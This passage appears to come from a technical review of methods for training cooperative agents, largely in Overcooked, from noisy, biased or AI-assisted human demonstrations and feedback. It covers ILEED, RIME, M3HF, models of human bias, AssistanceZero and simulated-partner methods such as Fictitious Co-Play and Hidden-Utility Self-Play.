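Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it, but use there was already too low for a group of 50 to show whether the request helped. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered data quality. Some researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) worry that a warning against AI may prompt participants to use it. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic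 Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial with about 4,000 people to test how pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties affect AI use. The bonuses are especially relevant to cooperative games, where researchers may pay demonstrators by score.

Raters who consult the same chatbot would also distort the Dawid-Skene method's estimates. Suppose two of three raters paste in its answers, which are right 70% of the time, while the third works alone and is right 90% of the time. The first two always match, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. It estimates the third rater's accuracy as their rate of agreement with the other two, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. An agent trained on the resulting labels would learn behavior that the chatbot rates highly.

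None of these studies looked for AI players in a cooperative game. Language models can already write programs that play Overcooked well, and a participant could let one play for them, although a chatbot that takes seconds to choose each move would struggle in real time. A clone trained on recordings of such a program would learn its habits as if they were human. Researchers could record a small group in person, as Zhang and colleagues did for their survey, and compare the rest of the data with play they know is human.

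## Correcting errors by weighting feedback and modelling the person

Excluding unreliable participants also discards the good answers they gave, and a team with eight recorded games per kitchen can't spare many games. Researchers can instead keep the data and correct it, either by giving doubtful parts less weight or by modelling how people err. They can also change the task so that people's answers fit the model of human behaviour the algorithm already uses. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't tell a bias from a preference by behaviour alone, so all of these corrections require some assumption about what people want.

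### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A behaviour clone treats a novice's moves and an expert's as equally good examples. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let the learner work out whom to imitate. Their method, ILEED, needs to know who made each recording but not how good anyone is. It assumes that a demonstrator takes action a with probability:

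P(a) = ρπ(a) + (1 − ρ)/N

Here π(a) is the probability that an ideal player would take the action, N is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the demonstrator's skill. A person with a ρ of 1 plays ideally, and one with a ρ of 0 chooses actions at random. The learner finds the ideal policy and the skill levels that together make the recorded actions most probable. With every ρ set to 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

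Suppose an expert (ρ = 0.9) and a novice (ρ = 0.3) reach the same position in Overcooked, where only one of six actions is right. The expert adds an onion to the pot and the novice walks away. If all six actions seemed equally likely to be right beforehand, there is now an 88% probability that adding the onion is right and a 6% probability that walking away is. A behavioural clone trained on these two moves would make each half the time. The Dawid-Skene method weights raters in a similar way, but two demonstrators seldom face the same situation, so ILEED has to estimate skill across different situations.

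Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Trained on all six people's recordings, it succeeded 78% of the time, the same as a strong form of behaviour cloning. Over seven combinations of better, middling and worse operators, it averaged 66.4%, against 61.6% for behaviour cloning. Its lead was nearly seven points with only the two best operators and zero with all six, which is odd if the benefit comes from discounting weak demonstrators. But each figure averages only three training runs, so the pattern may be due to chance.

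ILEED's skill estimates look sensible. The researchers gave it chess endgames from players in five rating bands, but not the ratings or the rules of chess. Its estimates rose from 0.921 for the lowest band to 0.933 for the highest, although it barely distinguished the top two bands.

ILEED can also estimate a different skill level for each situation. In a simulation with three small tasks, each demonstrator was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 overall, while ILEED scored 0.70 by copying each demonstrator on the task they were expert at. When all three were expert at everything, they scored 0.94 and ILEED scored 0.89, so the correction slightly lowers the score when no demonstrator needs it.

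ILEED separates mistakes from intentions by assuming that everyone is aiming for the same ideal policy and that their mistakes are spread evenly over all the actions. This means it can't represent a shared habit. If every cook uses the nearer pot 80% of the time out of habit, its estimate of the ideal policy will do the same. Like the Dawid-Skene method, it also tends to underestimate the skill of people who follow a minority convention.

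Even when mistakes are random, the same behaviour may have more than one explanation. A player who goes left 60% of the time may be a skilled player in a position where both directions are reasonable, or a careless player in a position where only left is correct. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the method can find the ideal policy under certain conditions, but one of these is that the skills each situation requires are already known.

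### Filtering doubtful preferences

When people compare clips of an agent's behaviour, *RIME* assesses each answer separately, without considering who gave it. Its reward model predicts how likely each answer is. The method trains on plausible answers and leaves out unlikely ones, but if an answer's predicted probability is below 1 in 1,000, the method treats that answer as a mistake and reverses it.

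The reward model learned from the same answers it evaluates, so early errors can mislead the filter. To give the model a better start, the method first trains it to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions. On a simulated walking task with 30% wrong answers, the standard algorithm scored 431. This initial training alone raised the score to 483 and the filter alone to 457, gains well within the variation between runs, but together they raised it to 741.

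A simpler rule that drops the worst-fitting answers did almost as well on two of four tasks. *RIME* did no better than the standard algorithm on a simulated running task, averaged over error rates up to 30%.

Filtering doesn't replace the information that errors destroy. With 500 comparisons on the walking task, the score fell from 909 with 10% wrong answers to 493 with 30%. Doubling the comparisons raised it only to 741. This roughly matches a simple statistical estimate. With 10% random errors, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 80 percentage points, and with 30% by only 40. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of this margin, so making up the difference would take about four times as many.

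The researchers also recruited five students with no knowledge of robotics, who made 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. By the same calculation, 100 answers with 40% random errors are worth at most about four reliable ones, which seems too few to teach a backflip. Many of the disagreements therefore probably occurred when the two options were nearly equal, or when the students wanted a slightly different backflip than the experts did.

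In later tests by Li, Kethireddy and Das, the filter didn't reliably help. It works only if wrong answers stand out. If most raters share a bias, the reward model learns that bias, and the filter will discard or reverse the minority's correct answers.

### Turning written advice into rewards

People can't explain what an agent should do differently if they can only compare its behaviours. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let people give agents advice in ordinary language, then used the agents' game score to check whether the advice helped. They tested the method on a version of Overcooked in which three agents chop vegetables and deliver a salad. Each agent sees only the area around it, and the team gets 200 points for a correct salad.

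Training pauses after every 5,000 games so that a person can watch a recording and comment. A language model (GPT-4o) works out which agent the comment is about, picks one of several reward templates and fills it in. If the person writes that the red chef should be responsible for the onion, the new reward is minus the distance between the red chef and the onion, so the chef gets more reward for staying close to it. Other templates reward a particular action, such as chopping, or a particular result. People gave advice at most five times during training.

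Each agent then trains on a weighted sum of the original task reward and all the rewards made from advice:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_M R_M

R₁ is the task reward and R_M comes from the newest advice. The weights change in four steps:

1. The newest reward gets a weight of 1/M.
2. Every older weight w_m is multiplied by α^(M − m), where α is between 0 and 1, so the oldest rewards shrink fastest.
3. All the weights are divided by their total, so that they add up to 1.
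4. After training, the newest weight goes up by β if the agents' score on the original task has improved. Otherwise it goes down by β, but not below zero.

Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.1, and the task reward and one piece of advice have weights of 0.64 and 0.36. A second piece of advice starts with a weight of 1/3. After decay and rescaling, the three weights become 0.44, 0.27 and 0.28. If the task score improves, the newest weight rises to 0.38; otherwise it falls to 0.18.

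So bad advice affects thousands of games before it is checked, and may keep much of its weight afterwards. As written, the rule applies the check only to the newest reward, so each piece of advice is checked once and after that its weight only decays. The weight of the task reward decays too, because it is the oldest. With α = 0.9 and no changes from the check, its share of the total weight falls to 64%, 44%, 31%, 21% and 14% over five rounds of advice. The check still uses the original score, but that score makes up less and less of the reward the agents are trained on.

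Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the average result in a kitchen divided by a counter, where the agents had to make a salad with three ingredients.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Advice turned directly into rewards | 45.3 |
| Language model sorts the advice and fills in templates, weights not adjusted | 68.7 |
| Full method | 102.7 |
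| Advice at the start of training only | 43.1 |

Adjusting the weights added 34 points, more than the 23 from structuring the advice. The size of the overall advantage is less clear, since the paper elsewhere reports 164.8 for the full method on the same task. Agents without advice reached 27.4. Agents given a hand-written bonus for picking up or chopping any ingredient reached 94.9 without human feedback during training, though they took longer, so some of the benefit of people's advice came from more frequent reward.

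Wang and colleagues then gave the agents deliberately wrong feedback in every round. The agents' performance stayed slightly below that of the same learning algorithm without advice. This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the feedback, and the example they give is false praise that the agents had made two salads successfully and had "nothing to improve". Such praise is hard to turn into a reward that does much damage. Advice to guard the wrong ingredient, or to keep out of a corridor the team needs, would be a harder test.

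The paper also proves that the final task score is at least the starting score plus the gains from helpful advice, minus a limited loss. The proof assumes that the agents learn nearly the best policy for each reward and that their change in score is measured accurately. It also treats bad advice as quickly losing influence, which the single adjustment doesn't guarantee. The limit on the loss contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The paper sets γ to 0.99, which makes this factor 200, so the limit could exceed any score the agents can achieve.

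More fundamentally, the safeguard needs a task reward that researchers trust. Overcooked has one, but a household robot may not, and if its owner's feedback is the only source of reward, researchers have nothing to check that feedback against. Even with a trusted reward, the method can discount good advice. If a person asks an agent to leave room for the other cook and the team scores a few points lower as a result, the method will give that request less weight, however much the person cares about it.

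### Learning a person's biases

Researchers use weighting methods to decide how much to trust an answer. If they knew how a person's goals turn into behaviour, they could also use biased answers by working backwards to the goals. For example, a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, works several late nights and still misses the deadline probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes people plan well may instead infer that the student enjoys late nights.

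In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's planning process from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward and output the policy the person would follow. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's policy matched the person's behaviour.

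Learning both a person's biases and their goals from behaviour requires extra assumptions. One is that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so a bias seen in one can explain behaviour in another. This rules out some explanations, but it is still possible that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans as badly as possible. Shah and colleagues tried two ways to rule this out. In one version, the learner was given the person's goal in some tasks. In the other, it was given no goals but started with a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

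They tested both on simulated people moving around small maps with rewards and hazards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to a small nearby reward or took a detour to avoid the temptation. Half the simulated people also made random errors. The table shows how much of the possible reward an agent earned by pursuing the goals it had inferred, averaged over six kinds of simulated people, one of them unbiased.

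| How the learner modelled the person | No random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on the Boltzmann model | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learned from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network that started optimal and then adapted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner with a fixed, near-optimal model | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which can only approximate planning. That is true in the left-hand column, where even short-sighted and overconfident people mostly ended up in the right place. But with random errors, the exact planner lost half the reward, and learning the biases worked much better. A rough model that adapts may therefore be better than a precise one that leaves out a common kind of error.

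The starting assumption mattered most. Without known goals or the optimal start, the network earned about 3% of the possible reward, although it predicted the person's actions on new maps better than any other version. A model can therefore predict behaviour well without having found the right goals.

All of this took 8,000 examples per kind of person, far more than anyone is likely to collect from one participant. In the version with known goals, the learner was given the goal for 7,000 of them. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, which would break the assumption that a person's biases stay the same from one task to the next.

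Other researchers keep the Boltzmann model but make it more flexible. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets β, the reliability of a person's choices, vary from one situation to another. The model can then describe a cook who is careful at the stove but careless in the corridor, but goals become harder to infer. In the two-pot example, the inferred advantage of the nearer pot is 1.39 when β is 1 but only 0.14 when β is 10. If the learner can choose β freely for that situation, both answers fit the cook's choices equally well.

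### Habits that persist

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as a fresh accident, so someone's past mistakes don't help it predict the next one. Real people repeat themselves. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give a probability to each whole policy instead of to each separate action:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

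In a model of whole policies, better policies are more likely, but a person who has a slightly bad one keeps it. Suppose that 5% of cooks habitually carry onions the long way round a counter, the rest take the short way, and everyone departs from their habit on 10% of trips. Before seeing a cook move, this model and one with independent errors both predict the long way with a probability of 14%. After the cook takes the long way twice, the model with independent errors still predicts 14% for the next trip, while the model of whole policies predicts 75%, rising to 90% after four long trips. The same reasoning would let a robot in the earlier corridor example learn which side a person keeps to.

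There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random set of numbers into a policy. Each set of numbers defines one simulated person. The network learns to produce policies that score well but differ from one another. A second network, trained on thousands of simulated games, learns to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones.

Neither network needs recordings of people, but the model predicted real players in three Overcooked kitchens nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on other people's games. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. The ordinary Boltzmann model and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing.

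Agents trained with these simulated people also worked better with a test clone than agents trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model, and almost as well as agents trained with a clone. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test these agents with real people. An agent that could remember its partner's earlier moves did about as well as one that couldn't, which is surprising if the advantage comes from recognising a partner's habits. Either agents with memory are hard to train, as the researchers suggest, or the agents benefited mainly from practising with varied partners.

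The method assumes that the reward is already known and that people are close to optimal, so it counts every lasting departure from the best policy as a habit without finding out whether it is a bias. In Overcooked, that is reasonable for someone who wants points. But a cook who takes a longer route may prefer to stay out of the partner's way, and the model would make the same predictions for that cook as for one who does so out of habit. If the reward were unknown, the learner would again have to decide whether the cook has a bad habit or a different goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better model of behaviour will also help to infer unknown rewards, but they leave this to future work.

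### Helping with a goal the agent can't see

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows, and the agent learns about it from what the person does. The agent has no separate feedback score to maximise, so it gains nothing by persuading the person to rate it highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with about ten in earlier studies.

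The person can see a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one. At every step, the assistant estimates which type of block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It searches for the sequence of moves that should score the most points, given its uncertainty. It can safely dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but has to wait for more evidence before adding decorations. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because almost every block it placed early in training was wrong.

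How the assistant should interpret a correction depends on its model of the person. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a wall should be four blocks high and a 20% chance that it should be three. The person then breaks one of the top blocks. If people do this 30% of the time when the wall is too high, and 1% of the time by accident when it is the right height, the chance that it should be three blocks high rises to 88%, and the assistant should remove the rest of the row. If the accident rate is 10%, the chance rises only to 43%, and the assistant should wait. An assistant that underestimated this rate could remove a row that probably belongs there.

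Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over a total of 18 sessions. Half of the time the people worked alone, and the other half an experienced player helped them. The researchers then compared eight models of human behavior. The table shows four of them, and lower prediction error is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes | In 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
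| Reinforcement learning with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising planner | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that only maximised reward built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The clone predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The researchers chose a model that combines the two approaches, searching for rewarding moves but favouring those to which the clone assigns higher probability. With this model as the builder, the finished assistant placed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179.

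In a user study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked in random order alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate the experienced player, and with the experienced player. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that it could learn from corrections. For instance, after they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed several more.

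The blueprint makes it possible to separate bias from preference. Because the researchers set the goal, they knew during the recordings that a misplaced block was a mistake and not a matter of taste. This resembles Shah and colleagues' version with known goals, in which researchers learn how people pursue a goal they were given, then use that knowledge when the goal is hidden. Participants in the human study also copied a blueprint. But people who design a house as they go may change their minds, and the assistant would have to treat an abandoned plan as a mistake, because its model allows only one fixed goal per house.

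The assistant also assumes a set of possible goals. It learned what houses look like from a collection of player-built houses, which did not include the houses used in the tests. If a person wanted to build something very unlike the houses in the collection, the assistant would keep "correcting" the structure towards something more conventional. Its uncertainty over 10⁴⁰⁰ goals helps only if the person's goal is among them.

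### Changing how people answer

The methods above adapt the algorithm to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to adapt people to the algorithm. A learning algorithm has to assume a rule by which people compare two clips, and most assume that people prefer the clip with more total reward. But people may instead judge the quality of the decisions and prefer the clip with less regret, meaning a smaller loss compared with the best possible play.

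The two rules can predict opposite preferences. Suppose a car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is four moves away. In one clip, it drives three squares away from the destination, collecting a coin on each, for a total of 0. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. Someone who counts the points in each clip prefers the detour, but someone who judges the decisions prefers the direct route, because the detour leaves the car seven moves from its destination and 3 points worse off overall. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the probability of choosing the detour is 95% with the first rule and 5% with the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule would therefore infer nearly the opposite from the same answer.

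Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants how a similar driving game was scored and had them compare pairs of routes. Some participants saw each route's total reward or regret on the screen. Others practised calculating one of these with feedback, then either stayed with the same game or switched to a new one with spaceships. For a third set, only the question changed. Controls were asked "Which path do you prefer?", while others were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

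| Change | Intended rule | People per group | Did answers move towards the rule? | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Total reward | 39–42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 42–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Total reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Total reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
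| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Total reward | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing participants the numbers had a clear effect, but it isn't practical, because a team that could calculate them would already know the reward it was trying to learn. Training participants is more useful. The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the new game because calculating regret tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's answers were also already fairly close to the regret rule, which left less room for improvement. When people naturally follow one rule, it may be easier to adapt the algorithm to that rule than to train people to follow another.

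The p-values for the small groups are probably too low, because the tests seem to treat each answer as independent. Ten people who each give 50 answers provide 500 answers, but if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, those 500 provide only about as much information as 46 independent answers. The researchers judged the inferred rewards by comparing graphs, without a statistical test.

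Following the intended rule more closely doesn't always improve the result either. People trained to judge by total reward did so, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from their answers. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the rule, which can leave several rewards equally consistent with the answers. The wording of a question can also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where a route would leave the car. It shifted their answers towards the regret rule (p < 0.05), but not significantly towards the intended one.

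Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They could check this in their game because they had told participants what every coin and move was worth. A team trying to find out what people want has no such standard. People trained to count points will give more consistent answers and agree with one another more often, whether or not points are what they care about. The data would then do better on the usual quality checks even if the training had removed a real preference from it.

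Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game illustrates this risk for cooperative agents. When targets were scarce, the agent with the best team score was unpopular, partly because it took targets that people were chasing. If those participants had first learned to judge partners by team score, more of them would presumably have chosen that agent. An algorithm trained on their choices would then have inferred the team score more accurately but learned less about which partner people wanted to play with.

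Training people to behave more rationally can also remove useful information. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person standing near a hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away from the hole regardless of which reward they prefer, so their behaviour reveals nothing about their preference. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they like better, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer their preference.

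The risk is smallest when the goal is public and the intervention only clarifies the question. If everyone agrees that an agent should deliver soup, telling raters to judge its decisions and not its luck is just good instruction. The risk is greatest when the raters' own wishes are the goal. A team can then give a random half of its raters the neutral question and check whether the reward inferred from the trained half predicts the other half's choices. If it doesn't, the training may have changed what people said they wanted, or the neutral answers may follow a different rule, and the team would need to ask the raters for their reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting answers to both kinds of question, about total reward and about regret. An agent that is supposed to help people needs to know both that they would rather win a lottery than lose it, which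 can be learned from answers about total reward, and that they think buying a ticket is a mistake, which can be learned from answers about regret.

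## Training with simulated partners

The corrections described so far all start from people's answers or recordings. Researchers can also train an agent entirely with simulated partners and recruit people only to test it, which saves a great deal of human time. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained each policy for 100 million steps, which would take a person more than seven months of non-stop play at five steps a second. But the researchers have to decide how the simulated partners behave, so they rely on assumptions about people instead of data.

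### Self-play agents and their earlier versions

Strouse built the partner pool for Fictitious Co-Play from 32 self-play agents that differed only in the random starting weights of their neural networks. Because the agents learned separately, they could settle on different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The pool included three versions of each agent, for a total of 96 partners: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. The earlier versions required no extra training because they were produced in the course of training the finished agents.

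A new agent then trained with partners drawn at random from the pool. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them. The method assumes that people differ in conventions and skill but all want to score points.

The earlier versions turned out to matter most. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full pool | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied network designs |
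|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varying the network designs helped only when the pool lacked earlier versions of the networks. A half-trained network gets into positions that a skilled pair would avoid, though it isn't much like a human beginner. It may also stand still more than a fully trained one. Strouse found that people rarely moved, which is unusual for fully trained self-play agents but common among the weaker partners in the pool.

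In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a behaviour clone (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the other three (p < 0.05).

The comparison with the clone was not entirely fair, because the clone learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as much data as the clones in Carroll and colleagues' original study. The result shows that a varied pool can beat a clone built from very little data, but not that it would beat a better one.

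### Working around a partner

An agent can score well with many partners by not relying on any of them. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, argue that Fictitious Co-Play encourages this. They designed a kitchen in which soups with mixed ingredients earn more, but the cooks have to pass ingredients across a counter to make them. A pair of hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408, and a pair that cooked separately scored 306. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored about as much as the pair that cooked separately, and people who played with these agents didn't do much better. In a study with 50 people, every approach tested scored below the pair of programs that shared ingredients.

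Paleja and colleagues suspect that the untrained third of the pool is to blame, because an agent can't rely on a partner who acts at random. Their scores allow a rough check. Suppose that an agent that tries to share earns nothing with a random partner, while an agent that cooks alone beside one earns half of 306, or 153. If a fraction q of the partners are random, the averages are:

sharing: 408(1 − q)

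cooking separately: 306(1 − q) + 153q

Cooking separately is better only if q is above 40%. One-third is therefore slightly too low, but q would exceed 40% if the half-trained partners also failed to share in more than a fifth of their games.

An agent that recognises its partner within a few seconds could avoid this choice, and the original Fictitious Co-Play agents did have a memory. It's also possible that the fully trained partners in the pool never learned to share, so the new agent had nobody to share with. The low scores show that a varied pool doesn't guarantee real teamwork, but their cause is uncertain.

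### Partners with goals of their own

Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned by trying to score points. Yu and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better way to earn points, and every partner in the pool learned to make only onion soup.

Suppose a person dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. The agent has never trained with such a partner. It ignores what the person is doing and adds onions to the pot the person has started filling with tomatoes, which makes a worthless mixture. Training with more self-play agents wouldn't help if they all made onion soup too.

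Yu and colleagues developed Hidden-Utility Self-Play to include partners who want something other than points. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers list events that a partner might care about, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. At each time step, a list of numbers called φ records which of these events occurred.
2. The computer draws a random weight for each event. These weights, w, define what one simulated partner likes and dislikes.
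3. The partner learns to maximise its own hidden reward, while a second agent that plays with it learns to maximise the game's score. The computer repeats this with many sets of weights.
4. The computer removes partners that behave almost alike.
5. The final agent trains with partners drawn at random from the remaining pool and learns the best response to them, measured by the game's score.

The hidden reward at each step is:

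φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_m w_m

For example, suppose a partner's weights are 20 for delivering any soup, −10 for picking up an onion and 0 for picking up a tomato. Making a three-onion soup alone earns it 20 − 3 × 10 = −10. A tomato soup earns it 20, so it will walk to the distant tomatoes. The final agent can't see these weights and has to respond to what the partner does.

The method removes duplicates because many different weights produce the same behaviour. For example, a partner that gets −10 for an onion and one that gets −11 will both cook only tomatoes. To find duplicates, the method counts how often each event happens in each partner's games and adds up the differences between partners, adjusting for how common each event is. It starts with one partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference.

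Suppose partner A uses 30 onions and no tomatoes per game, B uses 29 onions and 1 tomato, and C uses 20 tomatoes and no onions. Without the adjustment, A differs from B by 2 and from C by 50. If the method starts with A and can add one more partner, it picks C. When Yu and colleagues left out this step, the final agent did worse in two of three kitchens, even though its pool had 54 partners instead of 36.

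Half of the final pool still consisted of partners trained on the game's score, with a bonus for variety. The agent did worse without them in the most complicated of the three kitchens. An agent that has practised only with eccentric partners may be less prepared for someone who is just trying to score points.

### Tests with tomato cooks and real people

Yu and colleagues first tested the agent with hand-written programs that had strong preferences. With a program that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the agent scored 278, while agents trained with three other methods that used partner pools, including Fictitious Co-Play, scored between 16 and 23. The agent let the program fill the pot with tomatoes and did not spoil the soup by adding onions.

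The advantage was much smaller with clones of human players. Across three onion-only kitchens, the new agent was clearly ahead in one and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Better training mattered far more than the choice of method. In one position in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the best previously published score was 141, while the study's own version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 283 and Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored 300. Comparing methods across studies can therefore be very misleading.

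Sixty volunteers then played with the agents, about 12 in each of five kitchens. In the first stage, they played however they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness. They preferred the Hidden-Utility agent by a clear margin. This stage deliberately included the kind of experimenting by participants that Carroll and colleagues had partly filtered out of their results.

In the second stage, the volunteers tried to score as many points as possible. The agents scored about the same in two of the onion-only kitchens, but the new agent scored significantly higher in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions across the counter. In Many Orders, another new kitchen, the new agent scored 383 and the other agents scored between 317 and 324. It used the middle of three pots much more often, so its advantage there may have come from a better general strategy as well as from accounting for people's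 preferences.

Distant Tomato provides more direct evidence. When a pot already contained tomatoes, the new agent correctly added another tomato an average of 1.41 times per game, while the other agents never did. It also added the wrong ingredient less often (0.21 times, against 0.37 to 0.41 for the others). With people who preferred onions, it scored 340, within the range of the other agents, so preparing it for partners who prefer tomatoes did not obviously lower its score. But about 12 participants in this kitchen are too few to establish how many people have such preferences or how strong they are.

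The agent adapts to a partner's preferences without sharing them. Its reward is always the game's score, so it helps a partner who prefers tomato soup because doing so is the best way to score with that partner. One test program kept putting dishes on the counters. The new agent coped better with the clutter than the other agents did, so it scored 79 with this program in Counter Circuit, while they scored 53 to 57. If a person really wanted dishes on the counters, the agent would have no reason to help.

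### What a hidden reward can represent

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward, meaning that neither player could gain by changing their behaviour alone. The result covers people with odd habits and people who act partly at random, as long as the probabilities of their actions depend only on the current situation.

The pool of simulated partners doesn't cover people who learn during the session, become tired or change their route because the agent blocked them a minute ago. In the earlier corridor example, it covers a person who always keeps left, but not one who switches sides after a collision. The researchers acknowledge this limit by describing the people it covers as "non-adaptive and consistent". Real players adapt a great deal, so a pool of partners who never adapt has the same drawback as a behaviour clone.

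Even if people are perfectly consistent, the theorem doesn't show that random weights will produce realistic partners. A hidden reward of zero for every event would satisfy the theorem, because every way of playing is optimal for a partner who never gains or loses anything. But self-play with that reward would not find the behaviour of any particular person.

The list of events determines which preferences the pool can include. If the list contains only ingredients, dishes and deliveries, no weight can directly express a wish to go clockwise or to keep away from the other cook. Choosing the events requires knowledge of the task, which Yu and colleagues name as a main limitation. The relevant events are easier to list for a cooking game than for a real home.

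### Partners with known biases

Researchers can also take their assumptions from psychology. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained an agent as the best response to a pool of partners with built-in human biases. The project page *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* gives three examples: confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs), anchoring (staying too close to a first estimate) and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains).

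Some of these biases produce behaviour that random event weights would not produce. Suppose a shortcut has an even chance of saving 4 steps or adding 3. It saves half a step on average, but a partner who counts losses double values it at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = −1 and avoids it. Simulating confirmation bias also requires a partner with memory. A cook who has decided that the agent never brings dishes might keep fetching them after the agent has started to help.

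Bansal and colleagues report better results in Overcooked when the pool of simulated partners includes human biases, but their published summary gives no figures and mentions no test with people. The approach also depends on choosing the right biases and how strong to make them. Psychologists measured many of these biases using choices about money or written questions, and people may not show them to the same degree in a fast-paced cooking game.

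### Learning a range of playing styles

GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, learns the range of possible partners from recorded games. One part of the model compresses a game into 16 numbers that describe the player's style. Another part predicts the player's next move from these numbers and the player's past moves.

Training rewards the model for accurate predictions and penalizes it if the style numbers stray too far from a standard bell curve. The penalty keeps similar styles close together, so a new set of numbers usually produces a plausible player. The computer draws new style numbers for each practice game and keeps them until the game ends. The agent therefore practices with partners that have habits that last the whole game, which an ordinary clone of pooled recordings can't provide.

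The recordings can come from people or from a pool of simulated partners. To combine the two, the researchers first trained the model on simulated games. They then calculated the average style in a small set of human games and sampled new partners with styles near that average. They also adjusted the move-predicting part of the model to fit the human games better.

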